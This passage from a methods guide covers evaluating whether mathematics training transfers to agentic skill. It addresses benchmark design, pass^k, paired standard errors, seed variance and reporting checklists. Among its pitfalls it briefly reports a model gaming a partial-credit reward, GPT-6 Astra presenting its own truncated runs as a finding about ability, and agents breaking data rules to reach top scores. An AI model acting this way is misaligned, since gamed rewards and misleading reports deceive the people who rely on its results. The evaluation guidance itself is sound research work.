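Mehta and colleagues show how to avoid this. No score from their five outside benchmarks influenced the reward, the training settings, the choice of checkpoint or the decision to stop. They used 40 held-out office tasks only to confirm that training had worked, since these tasks had the same tools, templates and style of grading as the training set. They were still able to improve their methods without consulting the outside tests. An early version of the reward gave credit for parts of an attempt, and they abandoned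 it when they saw during training that the model had begun earning partial credit instead of finishing the task.

A small group can keep one development environment, where anyone may look at the results, and a sealed set of test environments. It chooses checkpoints by their scores on held-out mathematics problems, then runs the sealed tests once and reports every result. If someone looks at the test results early, the paper should disclose this and list the decisions made afterward.

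The scaffold also has to be final before the sealed tests begin, and the starting model has to run in the same one. The scaffold includes the prompt, tools, memory, sampling settings, and limits on turns, tokens and time. In September, Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI had changed several published scores within a day of announcing GPT-6 Astra. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had gone from 5.5% to 11.5% on one test, and OpenAI said the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers could not use.

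Time limits and scaffolding can also affect scores. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reports about 40 minutes per task for Astra and 75 for Sol, so a one-hour limit would probably hurt Sol far more. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 15.8%, but the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* notes that the newer models also had stronger scaffolding. The rise therefore can't be credited to the models alone.

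Limits can even lead to a false finding. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a finding about the models' abilities. A research group can make the same mistake if its trained model writes longer answers than the starting model, so it should count how many attempts hit a limit.

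### A complete design for a model trained only on mathematics

Suppose a group claims that A, its new method for fine-tuning on text-based mathematics problems, produces a better agent than GRPO does with the same problems and computation. The group starts from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which scored 12.9% on ALFWorld and 41.5% on τ²-bench in Kong and colleagues' tests, so both scores have room to rise and at least some room to fall.

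| Test | What is new after mathematics training | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Recent mathematics exam, in text | The problems | Did mathematics improve at all? |
| The same exam with a Python interpreter | A tool and its output | Can the model use its mathematics while acting? |
| ALFWorld | The subject, the actions and hidden information | Can it explore and recover from mistakes? |
| Sokoban in which a pushed box slides until it hits something | The same, plus moves it can't undo | Does it plan before acting? |
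| τ²-bench, retail | A policy, more tools and a customer | Does it ask, and wait for the reply? |
| Private equipment desk | The same, with invented tools, rules and records | Does the retail result depend on familiar material? |

The group writes the last environment itself. A simulated borrower asks to extend a loan or exchange a camera, and the agent has to follow a written policy. Some requests are impossible. If the agent releases a reservation, the next person in the queue gets the item, so the agent can't undo the release. A program generates the names and records. The group uses BabyAI as its development environment and doesn't use the agentic tests until it has chosen every checkpoint.

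It then compares five models:

- the starting model, without further training
- a copy trained on mathematics with A
- a copy trained on the same problems with GRPO
- a copy trained on the same problems with a reward only for the answer format
- a copy trained on separate ALFWorld and customer-service tasks

The last copy is used to check whether the tests can detect improvement. Similar training worked well for Kong and colleagues, so if the group's version produces no gain on the same tests, the most likely cause is a problem with the scaffold or the grader. In that case, the group can conclude little from a lack of improvement in A.

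To account for exposure, the group reruns the retail tasks with random codes as tool names. It also repeats the comparison of A with GRPO starting from an Olmo 3 model, because the group can search that model's training data. The group needs enough tasks and training runs to tell a real difference from chance.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Mathematics doesn't improve | The experiment can't show whether better mathematics makes a better agent |
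| Mathematics improves, no agentic score does, and the agent-trained copy gains | A's gain did not transfer to these environments |
| A and GRPO gain equally on the agentic tests | Mathematics training may help, but A has no advantage as a way to produce agents |
| The format-only copy gains as much as A | Better mathematics is not needed to explain the agentic gain |
| A gains in retail but not at the equipment desk | The gain probably depends on familiar tools, records or conventions |
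| A gains in ALFWorld and Sokoban but falls in both customer tests | The model may be acting without waiting for replies |
| A gains only on impossible requests | The model has probably become more passive |
| A beats GRPO on every agentic test, from both starting models | The advantage transfers to several kinds of agentic task |

The group can use transcripts to test some of these interpretations. If the customer scores fall, the group can count how often the agent called a tool before the customer had answered its question. If A gains in retail but not at the equipment desk, the rerun with coded tool names shows whether the names were responsible. The equipment desk might also be harder, so the group should use pilot tasks to adjust its difficulty until the starting model scores about the same there as in retail.

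A group that can run only three of the six tests should keep the mathematics exam in text, the retail tasks and the equipment desk. It could not distinguish trouble with irreversible actions from trouble with customers, but it could still find out whether the model improved at mathematics and at handling customers, and whether the improvement with customers carries over to new tools and rules.

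## Scoring agents and deciding whether a difference is real

Suppose the group runs its customer-service test once with each copy of the model. The copy trained with method A solves 56 of 100 tasks, and the copy trained with GRPO solves 50. Before claiming that A produces better agents, the group has to check how each copy reached its score and whether a six-task lead could be luck.

### Succeeding every time

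A shop needs an agent that handles a request like Hernandez's correctly every time a customer makes it. Yao and colleagues therefore proposed pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. If a model makes n attempts at a task and c succeed, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

and the benchmark score is the average over tasks. By contrast, pass@k requires only one success. A model that succeeds in six of eight attempts has a pass^2 of 54% and a pass@2 of 96%.

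pass@k is useful when something can pick out the successful attempt, as automated tests can for a program. In customer service, a failed first attempt may already have cancelled the wrong order.

An agent that always solves the same 60 of 100 tasks and an agent that has a 60% chance on every task both have a pass@1 of 60%. The first agent's pass^8, the chance of solving a task on all eight attempts, is also 60%. The second's is below 2%, even though its pass@8, the chance of solving a task at least once in eight attempts, is above 99%. Real agents fall in between. On τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o had a pass@1 of about 61% and a pass^8 of about 25%. With an equal chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have been reliable on some tasks and failed often or always on others.

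### Cost, errors and refusals

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine agentic benchmarks, making 21,730 attempts for about $40,000. On Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites, one combination of model and scaffold cost $171 and another $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two points. More reasoning effort left accuracy the same or lowered it in 21 of 36 comparisons.

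Dollar costs depend on the provider as well as the agent. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, calculated that the same job with the same model cost $0.08 through one scaffold and $1.86 through another. Most of the gap came from how much of the input the provider could reuse from its cache, which is billed at a lower price. Reporting token and action counts too makes costs easier to compare.

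Several other measures describe how an agent works:

| Measure | How to count it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Tool errors | Share of attempts with an error message, and how many of those still succeed | An agent that calls no tools makes no errors |
| Repeated actions | Share of actions identical to the previous one | Checking something twice can be sensible |
| Response to failure | Share of failed actions after which the agent tries something different | The new action can be just as wrong |
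| Repeated look-ups | Share of retrieved text that the agent had already seen | Long tasks may require rereading |
| Calls without needed information | Share of attempts in which a call depends on a reply or permission the agent doesn't have yet | A language model that identifies these calls can be wrong |
| Correct refusals | Share of impossible requests that the agent refuses for the right reason, and share of possible ones it wrongly refuses | Refusing everything looks perfect on the first share alone |

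Kong and colleagues used several of these measures. After training on mathematics with an interpreter, their model received an error message in 23.5% of its τ²-bench attempts, down from 32.6%. But on two of Kapoor and colleagues' science benchmarks, almost every attempt included a failed tool call, even when the agent solved the task. Agents that corrected a mistake during an attempt were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed, although mistakes may also be easier to correct on easier tasks.

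An agent's success rate can rise even as it stops using a useful skill. Kong and colleagues' text-trained model, for example, scored higher with an interpreter available but rarely used it. Very different failures can also get the same score. Many benchmarks give zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a customer's credit card number. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that booked flights with the wrong card.

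The best scores can come from unacceptable work. In 312 of Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's runs, agents tried to improve a program that predicts flight delays. Ten of these runs broke the rules on how to use the data, and those ten included the seven highest scores.

Reading transcripts can reveal such problems. Kapoor and colleagues had a language model search their transcripts and checked a sample by hand. They found that a scaffold distributed with τ-bench included examples from the benchmark, and had to discard the scaffold's results.

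### Could a six-task lead be luck?

A success rate p measured on n tasks has a standard error of

√( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard error is roughly how far the measured score tends to be from the score the model would get on all tasks of the same kind. With 100 tasks and a success rate near 50%, it is 5 points. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error of √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so if A's measured lead is 6 points, its true lead could be anywhere from −8 to +20 points.

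The group can do better because both copies attempted the same tasks. As Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains, comparing models task by task removes the noise that comes from some tasks being easier for both. Let d be the share of tasks that exactly one of the models solves, and δ the difference between their scores. The standard error of the difference is then

√( (d − δ²) / n )

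If the two copies disagree on 20 of the 100 tasks, A's copy must have won 13 of those and lost 7. The standard error is 4.4 points and the interval runs from −3 to +15, so the lead could still be due to chance.

To plan a larger test, the group needs to choose the smallest gain it wants to detect and how often it wants to detect it. The number of tasks needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of δ, at the usual 5% significance level, is

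n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (d − δ²) / δ²

Detecting a 5-point gain takes about 620 paired tasks if the two models disagree on 20% of them. Without pairing, each model would need about 1,570 tasks. The paired number depends heavily on the disagreement rate, d, and would be about 310 at 10% and about 930 at 30%.

The group can estimate d from pilot tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that d − δ² is usually close to p(1 − p). At a 50% success rate, that implies disagreement on about 25% of tasks, so a rate of 20% is slightly optimistic unless the copies are unusually similar.

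These formulas are less reliable for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual confidence intervals tend to be too narrow with fewer than a few hundred tasks. For paired results, an exact sign test is a simple alternative. It gives the probability that a fair coin would split the disagreements at least as unevenly as the models did, which is 26% for a split of 13 against 7.

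### Three published gains

Mehta and colleagues tested their model, which was trained on office tasks, once on each benchmark. They did not claim statistical significance because they lacked the task-by-task results needed to calculate intervals for every benchmark. The table shows what their gains would mean if the trained model and its starting model had different results on 20% of tasks. The size of Terminal-Bench 2 comes from *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026).

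| Benchmark | Tasks | Gain | Standard error | 95% interval | Tasks needed to detect this gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | +5.8 | 1.6 | +2.6 to +9.0 | 460 |
| Toolathlon | 108 | +9.6 | 4.2 | +1.4 to +17.8 | 160 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 89 | +2.8 | 4.7 | −6.5 to +12.1 | 2,000 |

The SWE-Bench Pro gain is the most convincing, even though it isn't the largest. Ritchie and colleagues' count of 77 newly solved tasks implies that the two models disagreed on about 15% of the tasks rather than 20%, which would make the standard error slightly smaller. However, many of the tasks come from the same software projects, and a model that can work well with a project's code may do better on all of its tasks. Miller found that allowing for related questions can make standard errors up to three times as large. Doubling the standard error in the table would bring zero into the interval.

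The Toolathlon gain is borderline. If the models disagreed on more than about 27% of tasks, its interval would include zero. Even at 20% disagreement, a sign test on 16 wins and 6 losses gives a p-value of 0.052, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

The Terminal-Bench 2 gain amounts to two or three tasks and could easily be luck. The trained model's scores on the two smaller benchmarks don't correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 108 and 89. They match 34 of 107 and 42 of 88, so one task may be missing from each run.

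### Attempts, customers and training runs

Repeating the same test gives a different score because the model can act differently each time. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 12 combinations of model, scaffold and sampling setting ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. They estimate that detecting a 2-point difference between agents on those tasks typically takes nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36.

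Setting the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most likely token, did not remove the variation, because small numerical differences in the computation can change which token that is. In one such case, two attempts at fixing a Django bug were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "search" and the other with "check". The first put its change in the wrong place, and the second fixed the bug. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because it changes the model's behaviour and can make scores vary more between tasks.

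Repeated attempts reduce only part of the uncertainty. For a comparison of two training methods, the variance of the measured difference is roughly

ω²/n + σ²/(n·K·R) + 2v/R

where n is the number of tasks, K the number of attempts per task and R the number of training runs per method. The first term reflects how much the methods' relative strength varies between tasks, the second reflects variation between attempts, and v is the variance between training runs of the same method.

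Suppose ω² is 0.05 and σ² is 0.15, which together match the 20% disagreement above. With 100 tasks and one trained copy per method, the standard error from tasks and attempts is 4.5 points for one attempt per task, 3.0 for four and 2.4 for 16. It can't fall below 2.2 without more tasks. Repeating attempts helps most when the two models are closely related. When Wang compared two models trained from the same checkpoint on SWE-bench Verified, variation between tasks contributed about a sixth as much to the standard error as variation between attempts.

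In τ²-bench, both the simulated customer's messages and the agent's actions vary between runs of the same task, so averaging over runs reduces the noise from both. The average does not measure how well the agent would do if a different model simulated the customer.

Adding tasks or attempts does not reduce the variation between training runs. If the scores of copies trained with the same method have a standard deviation of 3 points, comparing one copy per method adds noise with a standard deviation of 4.2 points to the measured difference. Training five copies per method would reduce that to 1.9 points. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite a study in which Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned one model 2,100 times, changing only the random seed, and got substantially different results.

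To show that one training method is better than another, a group has to repeat the training, preferably from more than one starting model, because a single run per method can only show that one trained model is better than another. All the Surge AI results in the table come from a single training run, so even the SWE-Bench Pro gain is evidence about one model rather than about office training in general.

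### Mathematics scores are noisy too

A claim that a gain in mathematics transfers also depends on that gain being real. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* that scores on small mathematics tests varied by 5 to 15 points between random seeds. Running the same model on different computing clusters changed its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points. One model scored 22.2% with one evaluation program and 17.7% with another.

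They then retested models that other teams had trained with RL from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, averaging AIME scores over ten seeds. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but in the retest Open-RS1 scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for the starting model. FastCuRL gained 7.6 points on AIME 2024 but only 4.7 on AIME 2025. Only DeepScaleR improved clearly across benchmarks, gaining 8.3 points on AIME 2024 and 8.0 on AIME 2025.

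Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for such small tests. Ten seeds give a fairly precise score on one exam's 30 questions, but a different exam could still give a different result. DeepScaleR's similar gains on two exams are therefore stronger evidence than either gain alone.

### Few environments and many tests

Adding tasks from the same environment doesn't show how well a result holds in other environments. Mehta and colleagues' gains on five benchmarks outside post-training average 5.4 points. Treating those benchmarks as a random sample of environments gives a 95% interval of about 2 to 9 points for the average gain, but they aren't a random sample, since some share tools with the training tasks. Reporting each environment separately keeps a large gain in one from hiding a loss in another.

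Kong and colleagues chose checkpoints using validation tasks from each copy's training domain, so that test scores did not influence the choice. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) split Terminal-Bench 2 into 36 tasks for development and 53 for the final test, with a similar mix of difficulty in each. Such a split leaves fewer tasks for the final test. If two agents' results differ on 20% of 53 tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 6 points.

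Keeping the best of several attempts can improve what a user gets without showing which agent is better. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that choosing the best of three attempts, among those that followed the rules, reliably produced a better program. But when they compared agents using three runs of each, the weaker agent came out ahead between 28% and 44% of the time. The improved programs also kept only a third of their gain when tested on flights from the following year, so a hidden test that closely resembles the development data can still overstate progress.

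Testing on many benchmarks makes a false discovery more likely. If a method has no effect, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 23% with five independent tests and 64% with 20. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 1% for five benchmarks. The SWE-Bench Pro gain would still be significant at that threshold, but the Toolathlon gain would not. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant after correction. Alternatively, researchers can name one main test in advance and treat the others as exploratory.

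A statistically insignificant difference doesn't prove that a model kept its skills. Kong and colleagues' text-trained model gained one point on τ²-bench over 100 tasks with eight attempts each. With the same ω² and σ² as before, the 95% interval would run from −4 to +6 points, so a real loss of several points would still be possible. To claim retention, researchers should decide in advance how large a loss they would accept, then show that the interval excludes any larger loss.

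### What a report should state

- The claim, the main test and the smallest gain that would matter, with a note of when the group fixed them.
- The starting model, what the group knows about its earlier training, and the data, computation and tuning that each method received.
- The number of training runs per method and the result of each run.
- How the group chose its checkpoints, and which test results anyone saw before the final evaluation.
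- The version of each test environment, the number of tasks, any groups of related tasks, and how the environment differs from the training.
- The scaffold, prompts, sampling settings, limits, hardware and evaluation software, and the model that played the customer.
- The number of attempts per task, with pass@1 and pass^k for every model, including the starting model.
- The difference between models in each environment, its 95% interval, and how many tasks each model solved that the other did not.
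- Tokens, actions and cost per task, and the prices used to calculate the cost.
- Tool errors, repeated actions, calls without needed information, and correct and incorrect refusals, with an account of how people checked these counts.
- Every benchmark the group ran, including those that showed no gain, and any correction for multiple tests.
- Task-by-task results and transcripts, or the reason for withholding them.
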